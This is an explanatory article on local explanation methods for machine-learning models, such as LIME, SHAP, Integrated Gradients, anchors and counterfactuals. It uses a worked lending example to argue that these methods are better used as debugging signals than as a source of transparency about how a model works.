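# Local explanations of machine-learning models: transparency or debugging signal?

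## Local explanations and what transparency means

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. The best-known tools for producing them, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), usually return a score for each piece of information that went into the model. Engineers in lending, medicine and other fields use these tools on models too complicated for anyone to read directly. Some people think the scores show how the model works, while others deny this, though a fair number of these critics would still use the scores to find faults.

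Lending is the usual example, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, work through an invented case. A bank's model estimates how likely each applicant is to default, and the bank turns down anyone whose estimate is above a cut-off. One unsuccessful applicant has four marks on file: a past delinquency, some credit inquiries, a short credit history and high utilisation, which means using up most of the credit already available. An explainer of the SHAP family compares this applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, and divides the gap between the two model scores among the four factors. Delinquency receives 3 points, inquiries 2.5, and the short history and high utilisation 2 each. (The points are log-odds, a scale on which each extra point multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7.)

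The bank's engineer can see all four numbers, but the applicant may see much less. United States law requires a lender to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal, but not to describe how or why any factor counted. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed naming the factors with the largest scores. If this applicant's letter gave two reasons, they would be the delinquency and the inquiries.

The letter would leave out the important effect of high utilisation. In the invented model, high utilisation and a short history together add 4 points, but either one alone adds nothing. Correcting the utilisation figure by itself would therefore take off 4 points, more than correcting the delinquency would. If that figure were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it, as Shanklin and colleagues point out.

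The engineer has the full list but is not much better off. A second model that adds 2 points for a short history and 2 for high utilisation, whether or not they occur together, yields exactly the same list.

| Factor | Score in the list | Drop if corrected alone, model with the combination | Drop if corrected alone, model that only adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
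| Short history | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Four factors, each set to either the applicant's value or the reference value, make sixteen combinations. The explainer reduces the model's outputs for these combinations to four numbers, and many different sets of sixteen outputs reduce to the same four numbers.

### Some vocabulary

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. Its inputs are called features, such as the number of late payments, and its output is called a prediction, even when it concerns the present. Developers fit the model to training data, such as past loans whose outcomes they know, and then measure its accuracy on test data, which are examples they held back.

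A good test result doesn't guarantee that a model will work well in use. Much of this literature still starts from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which notes that developers typically split one pool of examples at random into training and test data, so the two resemble each other. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered the asthma patients' risk. Lipton argues that people ask for explanations when they suspect this kind of gap between the test score and what they care about.

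A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. Whether a model counts as one depends partly on who is looking. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes opacity to developers from opacity to experts in the subject and to ordinary users.

A local explanation concerns a single case, while a global one describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. LIME, SHAP and similar methods have what *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed systems, calls a "point-in-time, prediction-level orientation". They are also post hoc, meaning that they are applied after training to a model that wasn't built to be understood. Explanations that score each feature, like the one in the loan case, are called feature attributions, and the reference profile used to compute the scores is called the background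 data, or baseline.

The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, one simple or structured enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. Credit scoring has long used such models. Lipton cites a technical report in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted features such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

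Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. How faithful an explanation appears can depend on the test. One common test keeps only the features that the explanation picks out and checks whether the prediction stays about the same. Another deletes those features and checks whether the prediction changes sharply. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so calling an explanation "faithful" means little without specifying the test.

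### Three things people call transparency

Much of the disagreement over local explanations arises because people use "transparency" to mean several things. Lipton uses the word for how a model works and distinguishes three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part, such as a single weight or a branch of a decision tree, has its own meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will reach a unique solution. Researchers still classify models this way, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does in its comparison of interpretable methods.

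Lipton questions the transparency of models usually considered easy to interpret. A linear model with thousands of features fails the simulatability test, and a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age or infancy.

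Lipton contrasts transparency with post hoc interpretation, which answers a looser question: "what else can the model tell me?" People likewise explain their decisions even though nobody can inspect the brain processes involved, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Such explanations can be useful, but they can also be plausible and false. Lipton's example is college admissions decisions that officials attribute to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is race or gender.

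Another kind of knowledge is how the model behaves across many inputs. A bank can run its model on a large set of applications, count the errors and compare refusal rates between groups without understanding the model's mechanism. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, count this as the great strength of testing and monitoring. Monitoring can detect many small disparities in loan decisions that a reader of individual explanations would miss. But somebody must decide in advance what to measure, and the figures may not be enough to tell why a problem has arisen.

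The remaining sense is about disclosure. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of AI systems that read tissue slides, define transparency as access to the information that outsiders need to scrutinise, reproduce, monitor and govern a system. That covers the make-up of the training data, the design, the intended use, performance in different groups of patients and the known ways of failing. (They cite Lipton as a precedent, which is odd, since Lipton's transparency is about mechanism.) They call a product explainable yet not transparent if the vendor supplies a heatmap with every slide, highlighting the regions that mattered, but withholds the model's design and the make-up of its training data. The reverse also happens, because a model with billions of parameters remains unreadable even when its developer publishes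 the data, design and weights.

Documents also have limits. Kim and Doshi-Velez imagine a self-driving car whose developers trained its lane-following system in sunny places. A reader of the records would know to worry about snow, but couldn't learn from them whether the car can drive in it.

The loan applicant's four scores provide very little of this. They contain no documentation, and they summarise the model's behaviour at only sixteen points around one person. As the table shows, they are compatible with at least two different mechanisms. The dispute over LIME and SHAP is mainly about whether a person can know how a model reaches its outputs, beyond seeing the outputs. "Transparency" without a qualifier is best kept for this knowledge of mechanism.

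### The two claims

Papers often imply that a local explanation makes the model transparent. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025), for instance, describes its lending models as accurate black boxes, uses SHAP and LIME to interpret them, and supports each applicant's decision with a LIME chart, which it calls a "personalised explanation". A reader could easily conclude that the models are now transparent.

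The other claim is that a local explanation is a useful clue to faults. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the standard case that practitioners need to check whether a model relies on meaningful patterns or spurious correlations, and that these tools help them do so. In an example from Kim and Doshi-Velez, an engineer inspects a system for detecting cash machines and finds that the explanation highlights the person standing in front of one, which nobody had thought to test for. Surveys of the field tend to list transparency and debugging side by side. *MLOps Spanning Whole Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), for example, gives transparency and information for debugging as separate goals of explanation.

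Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, draws on an earlier critique by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and argues that explanations which shift between near-identical cases create "a false impression of transparency". On this view, a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP output is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. Leonelli goes too far in saying that such explanations have no formal relationship to the model. The scores in the loan case add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's model score and the reference's, a property that *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) states formally for the same method. But this property relates the scores to the model's outputs, and Leonelli's objection is about the model's reasoning, so most of the objection still holds.

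Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a simple stand-in were completely faithful to a model, the model would itself be interpretable and need no explanation. Any explanation of a true black box is therefore either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument applies best to explanations meant to replace the whole model, which the loan scores are not. The scores are exactly correct by their own rule but still don't show how the model works. Better accuracy would not help, because the list of scores does not include that information.

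Readers tend to infer things that a local explanation does not show. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a small neural network on credit data and showed nine lay people a SHAP chart for an applicant called Alex, who had scored 31. The chart shows which features mattered most to the score and whether each raised or lowered it, but not what would happen if a feature changed. Four of the nine drew conclusions about that anyway. One reasoned that "those three features contributed negatively, so their values were low", and that Alex should raise them. In a larger online study, 54 people saw only the SHAP charts and a short note on what they convey. They correctly answered 67.6% of the questions whose answers were in the chart, but 49.3% of all questions. This implies that they were right on roughly 37% of the questions where the correct response was "cannot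 tell from this explanation".

These problems do little to weaken the other claim, because an explanation can meet a lower standard and still help find faults. Suppose the engineer at the bank notices a high score for the branch where people applied. This is a debugging signal, an observation that suggests a fault without proving it and should be tested directly. The engineer can change the branch on a few thousand applications, run them again and see whether the predictions change. If the score was misleading, the test will show it, and the bank will have lost only an afternoon. An applicant who believes the same misleading score explains their refusal can't run that test to find out otherwise.

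Several critics accept the claim about faults but reject the claim about transparency. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) hold that local approximations can help experts explore parts of a model for debugging, but give no evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy. They call the value of these approximations to the people a system judges "highly questionable". Afroogh and colleagues consider the tools useful for debugging but criticize the ambition to explain black boxes. Innani and colleagues find heatmaps valuable for debugging but insufficient for clinical use.

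The claim about faults still needs its own evidence. Shanklin and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of an error and lead an engineer to fix the wrong thing. If this happened often enough, the wasted time would make the tool a poor one.

The two claims reflect different views of what explanations are for. On the normative view, institutions owe people explanations that meet a standard of truth or justification. On the practical view, an explanation's value depends on how much it helps with a stated task, such as finding a fault.

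Much of that practical work falls under MLOps (machine learning operations), the practice of testing, releasing, monitoring and retraining models in production. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) records several competing definitions, some about getting models into production and others about managing their whole life cycle.

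## How the main local explainers produce an explanation

The common local explainers compare a model's output for one input with its behaviour on other inputs. They differ in which other inputs they use and how they summarise the comparison, so two of them can give different explanations of the same decision even when both work correctly.

Suppose a lender uses a very small model that approves a loan only if the applicant has a steady income (a = 1) and no recent default (b = 1). The model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Our applicant meets both conditions and gets a 1, while the other three combinations of a and b get a 0. As with short history and high utilisation in the bank's model, neither condition has any effect without the other. The lender's whole rule fits in a sentence, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

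### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to a complex model's outputs near the input being explained. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and designed it to work with any classifier, so it needs only the input, a way to run the model and some settings.

LIME starts by describing the input in parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a comment or patches of an image. It switches off random selections of these parts and runs the model on each altered version. It then fits a linear model to the results, using only a few of the parts and giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

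Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* shows this with a spam filter and the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". When some words are deleted, the filter's spam probability is 0.99 if "channel!" remains and 0.17 if it doesn't. A version missing one of the seven words gets a weight of 0.86, and one missing three gets 0.57. The surrogate gives a large positive weight to "channel!" and a weight of zero to the other words it lists.

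In symbols, LIME looks for

explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, x is the input and G is the family of surrogates allowed. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered input, z′ lists which parts are on or off, D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as z moves away from x. The penalty rules out surrogates with more than K non-zero weights. The program picks K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

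For the loan, suppose LIME runs all four combinations and weights them equally. The best linear surrogate is

g = −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b

This surrogate outputs 0.75 for our applicant, although the model outputs 1. For someone who meets neither condition it outputs −0.25, which is not a possible decision. Even the weights with the smallest squared error leave these gaps, because the lender's rule is not a sum of two separate effects. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too non-linear, even close to the input, for any linear explanation to be faithful. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered inputs and showing it to the user. Here the surrogate accounts for two thirds of the variance in the model's four outputs.

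The explanation depends heavily on the settings. If each changed feature halves a case's weight, the surrogate becomes roughly −0.44 + 0.67a + 0.67b. As the neighbourhood shrinks, it approaches −1 + a + b, which is right for our applicant and for anyone who differs in one feature, but outputs −1 for anyone who differs in both. So the weight on steady income can be anything from 0.5 to almost 1, depending on σ. If the user sets K to 1 and weights the cases equally, the surrogate is either 0.5a or 0.5b. The two fit equally well, so the explanation includes one condition and omits the other arbitrarily.

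LIME has another difficulty with tabular data. Molnar explains that it draws its altered rows from around the centre of the training data, not from around the person concerned, and that it ignores correlations between features. The Python version sets the width of the neighbourhood to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar knows of no good justification for that figure, and gives an example with a single feature in which a different width reverses the explanation. The advice is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense, which is a weak check.

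The user also chooses which parts of the input to vary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Switching patches of the image on and off can't reveal that rule, because the tone is in every patch.

LIME's weights therefore show only which few features would best predict the model's output on inputs like this one, if the features had separate effects that added up.

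### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as a common framework for six earlier methods, including LIME.

To divide the credit, SHAP needs to know what the model would output if only some of the features were known. Most models cannot run with gaps in the input. SHAP therefore fills the gaps with values from the background data, runs the model many times and takes the average. For a set S of known features, this average is the value function:

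v(S) = the average of f(x's values for S, background values for everything else)

In the loan example, all four combinations of a and b are equally common in the background data. If neither feature is known, the average output is 0.25. If only a = 1 is known, half of the filled-in cases have b = 1, so the average is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if only b = 1 is known. If both are known, the output is 1.

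SHAP then adds the features one at a time. If a comes first, it moves the average from 0.25 to 0.5 and is credited with 0.25. Adding b then moves it from 0.5 to 1, so b is credited with 0.5. If b comes first, the amounts swap. Each feature's SHAP value is its average credit over both orders, which is 0.375. The two values sum to 0.75, the difference between the applicant's output of 1 and the average of 0.25. *Understanding Tree SHAP for Simple Models*, part of the SHAP software's documentation, works through the same rule and gets the same numbers.

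With M features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ (s! (M − s − 1)! / M!) × (v(S with i added) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The user's main choice is the background data, and it can change the answer completely:

| Background data | Average output | Score for a | Score for b |
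|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally common | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Every case has a = 1, half have b = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Every case has a = 0 and b = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every case has a = 1 and b = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, steady income scores zero, even though the lender would refuse the loan if our applicant lost that income. The calculation is correct, because everyone in the background data also has a steady income, so having one doesn't explain why this applicant's output is above their average. A reader would be wrong to conclude from the zero that income didn't matter to the decision.

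SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* makes the same point with a model that predicts survival for anyone who is young or female. It explains the model's prediction for a young boy. Being young scores 0.385 and being male scores −0.145 when he is compared with the whole training set. When he is compared only with those who died, who are all adult men, being young scores 1 and being male scores 0. SHAP's developers say that changing the comparison group changes the question, from how the boy differs from a typical passenger to how he differs from those who died. They add that a well-defined comparison group often gives a clearer explanation. That is good advice, but it means a SHAP chart is incomplete without a description of its background data.

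There is also more than one way to fill in the missing features. Lundberg and Lee define the value function with a conditional expectation, in which the missing features take values that are typical given the known ones. They then assume that the features are independent, which lets them use values from the background data instead. Practical versions generally use this second method, according to lecture slides for the course Interpretable Machine Learning.

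The two versions can disagree, for example when a model uses only feature a but another feature, c, always equals a in the data. If half the cases have a = c = 1, the conditional version gives each feature 0.25 for such a case, so c gets credit although the model never uses it. The other version gives 0.5 to a and nothing to c, but it has to run the model on cases with a = 1 and c = 0, which never occur.

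Exact calculation quickly becomes expensive, because the number of sets doubles with each feature, and 30 features make over a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a linear surrogate, much as LIME does. The difference is in the weights. A set of s features gets the weight

(M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. For the empty set and the full set this is infinite, which forces the surrogate to be exact at the background average and at the applicant. LIME's surrogate for the loan missed the applicant's output by 0.25, and a SHAP surrogate cannot do that.

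Models made of many decision trees, which are common in lending, have their own faster methods. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) distinguish Background SHAP, which uses a background dataset, from Path-Dependent SHAP, which relies on the structure of the trees instead. Readers of a SHAP chart for such a model need to know which method produced it.

### Completeness, linearity and the models SHAP recovers

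An attribution method has completeness if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. With SHAP, the baseline output is the model's average output over the background data. Lundberg and Lee call completeness "local accuracy".

A method has linearity if, whenever one model is a weighted sum of two others, its feature scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. This explains why the bank's list showed 2 points each for a short history and high utilisation. That part of the bank's model is the lender's two-condition rule multiplied by 4, and each feature scores 0.5 under the rule when the reference applicant has neither a short history nor high utilisation.

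Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley formula is the only way to assign additive scores that have local accuracy and two further properties. One is that a feature missing from the input scores zero. The other, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. The proof assumes that a method of removing features has already been chosen, so it does not help in choosing between the rows of the table above, which all satisfy the theorem.

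For some models the scores are easy to interpret. Take a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_Mx_M + c. Learning feature i changes the average output by the same amount whichever features are already known, so every order gives the same credit:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ)

If a model adds half a point per thousand pounds of income, and the applicant earns £60,000 against an average of £40,000, income scores 10 points. (Lundberg and Lee print the constant c as the starting value, but this holds only if the features average zero. Otherwise the starting value is the model's output for the average input.)

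The same argument works for any additive model, meaning one that sums a separate curve for each feature. If hᵢ is the curve for feature i, then

φᵢ = hᵢ(xᵢ) − the average of hᵢ

In the Mindful Modeler newsletter post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar plots SHAP values against feature values for many cases. The points reproduce the slope of a linear model and trace the curve of an additive model. Molnar uses this to answer critics who think nobody can say what SHAP measures. For these models, SHAP recovers how the model works, apart from a constant.

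This depends on knowing that the model is additive, and as the bank's engineer found, we can't tell that from the scores alone. The additive model −0.5 + 0.75a + 0.75b has the same average output as the lender's rule and gives our applicant the same two scores. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove much more general results of this kind in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

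Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, measure how far a pair of features is from being additive. They take the average output with both features known, subtract the averages with each one known alone, and add back the average with neither known. For the loan this gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, whereas an additive model would give zero.

They also show that averaging over orders can hide how much a feature's contribution depends on the order. Their model gives a two-year-old boy in second class on the *Titanic* a 96% chance of survival. Second class lowers his chance by about 7 percentage points if ticket class enters the calculation before age, but raises it by 48 if it enters after. Both make sense because most second-class passengers were adults, but a small child was much more likely to survive there than in third class. SHAP averages over all orders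 and reports a single number for ticket class.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A neural network's output is usually smooth, so software can calculate its gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly with the others held fixed. The simplest gradient explanation lists these rates, one per feature, to show which features the output is most sensitive to at the exact input being explained. This method needs access to the network's derivatives, but no background data and hardly any choices by the user.

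The lender's rule is defined only for zeros and ones, so it has no gradient. But a network that has learned the rule also produces outputs for values in between, and it could do so in many ways. One network might compute f = a × b, which agrees with the rule on all four combinations and has a gradient of 1 for each feature for our applicant. Another network's output might rise steeply around the halfway point and then level off, so that its gradient for our applicant is almost 0 for both features. The two networks give the same decision for every real applicant and differ only on values between 0 and 1, such as half a steady income.

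The main weakness of plain gradients is that they are zero wherever the model's output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so the feature receives no credit, even though it is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

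SmoothGrad, a common modification, adds random noise to copies of the input and averages their gradients. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, describes it as a response to gradients that vary erratically from point to point. Galinkin also reports a result by Agarwal and colleagues that a version of LIME for continuous data gives, on average, the same explanation as SmoothGrad if both use the same noise. These seemingly different methods may therefore measure nearly the same thing.

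Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with flat regions in another way. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, adding up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For the network f = a × b, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the path passes through the points (α, α). The gradient with respect to each feature is α, which averages 0.5 over the path, so each feature scores 0.5. The scores sum to 1 − 0, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, as the method's completeness property requires.

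As with SHAP, the scores depend on what the user compares the input with. If the baseline is (1, 0), steady income scores 0 because it doesn't change along the path, and the clean record scores 1. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline for images, and for text a string of zeros in place of the numbers that represent the words. They want a baseline that contains no signal and gives a model output near zero. A lender has no obvious equivalent, since any baseline applicant would have a particular set of characteristics.

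Software approximates the integral with a sum, and the user also sets the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise developers to check the total. With their formula and 20 steps, the scores for a × b are 0.525 each, so the total is 5% too high.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness and linearity, but they can still divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. The first input is the smaller one all along that line, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley formula changes one input at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second change is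 made, whichever input that is, so each input gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other, which seems right.

Their original claim that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain properties has counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves corrected versions. In one, Integrated Gradients is the only method within a certain class that satisfies completeness, linearity and two further conditions. Like the theorem about SHAP, this result gives a reason to use the method only to someone who already wants those conditions.

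### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is enough on its own to keep the model's decision almost always the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, proposed the method two years later in *Anchors* (2018), partly because people could not tell how far a LIME explanation applied. One of their examples is a model that judges the tone of film reviews. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. That weight could mislead a reader about other sentences, because "not" does not have a positive effect in "not good". The anchor for the first sentence is "not" and "bad" together. If both words are present, the model almost always predicts a positive review. If either is missing, the rule makes no prediction.

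Two numbers describe a rule. Its precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the original input. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. The aim is to find

the rule A with the largest coverage, provided that P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues set the required precision τ at 0.95. The definition includes a second probability because the program only estimates precision from samples, and δ is the accepted risk that a rule's true precision is below τ despite the estimate. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes speeding up the search by reusing earlier rules, keeps this definition.

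In its simplest form, the search begins with an empty rule that applies to every input. It tries adding each condition that is true of the input being explained, keeps the one that seems to give the highest precision, and repeats until the rule is precise enough. To estimate precision on tabular data, it holds the features in the rule fixed and takes the others from rows in a validation dataset. It concentrates its model runs on the candidates that could still have the highest precision.

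For the loan, with all four combinations equally common, the rules "a = 1" and "b = 1" each have a precision of 0.5. The anchor is "a = 1 and b = 1", which has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. This is the first explanation to state the lender's condition for approval correctly. But if every background case has a = 1, "b = 1" alone has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. The search stops there and leaves out the steady income, just as SHAP gave it a score of 0.

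An input can also have more than one anchor. An applicant who meets neither condition has two, "a = 0" and "b = 0", each with perfect precision and a coverage of 0.5, and the program will probably show only one of them.

The rules for real models are less tidy. For a model trained on loans from the Lending Club website, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict "bad loan". For one applicant with a score between 649 and 699, the rule for "good loan" also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. They warn that such rules cover only part of what the model does, and that cases near the boundary between two decisions may need longer rules.

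### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. An anchor instead gives conditions that are enough to keep the decision the same.

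The user supplies the input, the output they would like to see and a way to measure the size of a change. Wachter and colleagues then search for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the original input. The program raises λ step by step, which increases the penalty for missing the desired output, until the solution's output is close enough to y′. It searches with the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks. This optimiser can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best, so the program starts it from several random points. The different solutions may also be useful, because the person can't always make the smallest change.

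Our approved applicant has two equally close counterfactuals, losing the steady income and acquiring a recent default, and either one leads to a refusal. This remains true if everyone in the background data has a steady income, the case in which SHAP gave that feature a 0 and the anchor left it out. For an applicant refused with a = 1 and b = 0, changing b is the only single change that leads to approval. An applicant who meets neither condition must change both features. Changing only one would still lead to a refusal, though someone might take SHAP's values for this applicant, −0.125 for each feature, to mean that it would get them halfway to a loan.

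Most of the difficulty lies in the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their median. Explanations found with this measure tend to change only a few features, so they are easy to put into a sentence. If more than half of the people in the data share the same value for a yes-or-no feature, its MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero, so the developer has to find another scale.

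Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the law school entrance test (the LSAT) and their race. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an LSAT score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With plain squared distance, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, which is far outside the normal range, and an LSAT score of 20.6 to get an average prediction. With the MAD formula and the same model, the student would have needed an LSAT score of 34.9 and no change in grade average.

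A program that searches for a counterfactual may not find the closest one. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual "strong" if it is the nearest input that gets a different decision, and "weak" if it is any input that does. Practical search methods guarantee only the weak kind. A bank that tells an applicant to earn £15,000 more may have overlooked a smaller change that would have been enough.

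A single counterfactual can be strong evidence about a model. For the two Black students among the five that Wachter and colleagues examined, every counterfactual with a valid value for race changed it to white, which showed that the network's predictions for these students depended on race. For the other three, the counterfactuals did not change race. Wachter and colleagues caution against concluding that race played no part in those predictions, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

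## What one explanation reveals about the rest of the model

Several recent theorems show that a local explanation of a complex model often gives no support for guesses about what the model would do with other inputs. But people rarely read an explanation only to learn about the case it covers. An applicant who sees that income counted in their favour will want to know whether a pay rise would help further. An engineer who sees a score of zero for postcode may conclude that the model ignores postcode.

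### From a score to nearby inputs

Consider a model with a single feature, income, which awards each applicant a number of points. In the background data, half the people earn £20,000 and half earn £60,000. Our applicant earns £40,000 and gets 6 points. Here are four models that fit this description, each changing in a straight line between the incomes shown:

| Model | Points at £20,000 | Points at £40,000 | Points at £60,000 | Background average | SHAP value of income | Effect of a pay rise |
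|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | More points |
| B | 8 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Fewer points |
| C | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 | More points |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | None |

Models A and B give the applicant the same points and the same SHAP value for income, but a pay rise would help under A and hurt under B. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Models C and D both give income a score of zero, even though C adds a point for every extra £5,000 and D ignores income. Any linear model, like C, gives a feature a score of zero when the person's value equals the background average, however large the feature's weight.

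Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that both inferences can fail for any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

To see why those properties cause trouble, suppose a developer adds a correction to model D that takes off 2 points at £20,000 and at £60,000, and does nothing for anyone earning close to £40,000. By completeness, the correction's own score equals its output for the applicant minus its average over the background, which is 0 − (−2) = 2. By linearity, income's score in the corrected model is the sum of the two scores, 0 + 2 = 2, although the model still gives 6 points to everyone near the applicant. A different correction could give income any other score.

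Bilodeau and colleagues set this up as a hypothesis test. A user wants to decide whether some claim about the model is true, such as "a pay rise would earn this applicant more points", and can look only at the scores. Sensitivity is the probability that the user answers yes when the claim is true, and specificity is the probability that they answer no when it is false. Both refer to the least favourable model in each group. Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, and any other guesser's figures also add up to 1. The theorem is that, for a complete and linear method and a rich enough class of models,

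sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

whatever rule the user follows to turn scores into answers. Models A and B show the reason. Their scores are identical, so any rule must treat them alike. If it answers yes with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p.

"Rich enough" means, roughly, that the class contains models that behave differently near the input and offset the difference elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't. In a linear model, the SHAP value of income is its weight multiplied by the applicant's income minus the average income. Anyone who knows the average can therefore work out the sign of the weight, unless the applicant's income is exactly average.

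The theorem covers two of the most common uses of attributions, which are finding a change that would get a person a different outcome (recourse) and checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Bilodeau and colleagues also describe cases in which the plain gradient gives the right answer but SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not. This makes sense because the gradient is the slope at the input, while the other two depend on the model's outputs at a baseline that may be far away.

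Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks trained on tabular and image data, because a result about the least favourable model might not matter much for the models people train. They varied how high a score must be before the user answers yes, and plotted correct detections against false alarms. The curves lay close to the line that random guessing would produce. On the tabular data, simpler methods that use only the input's neighbourhood sometimes did better.

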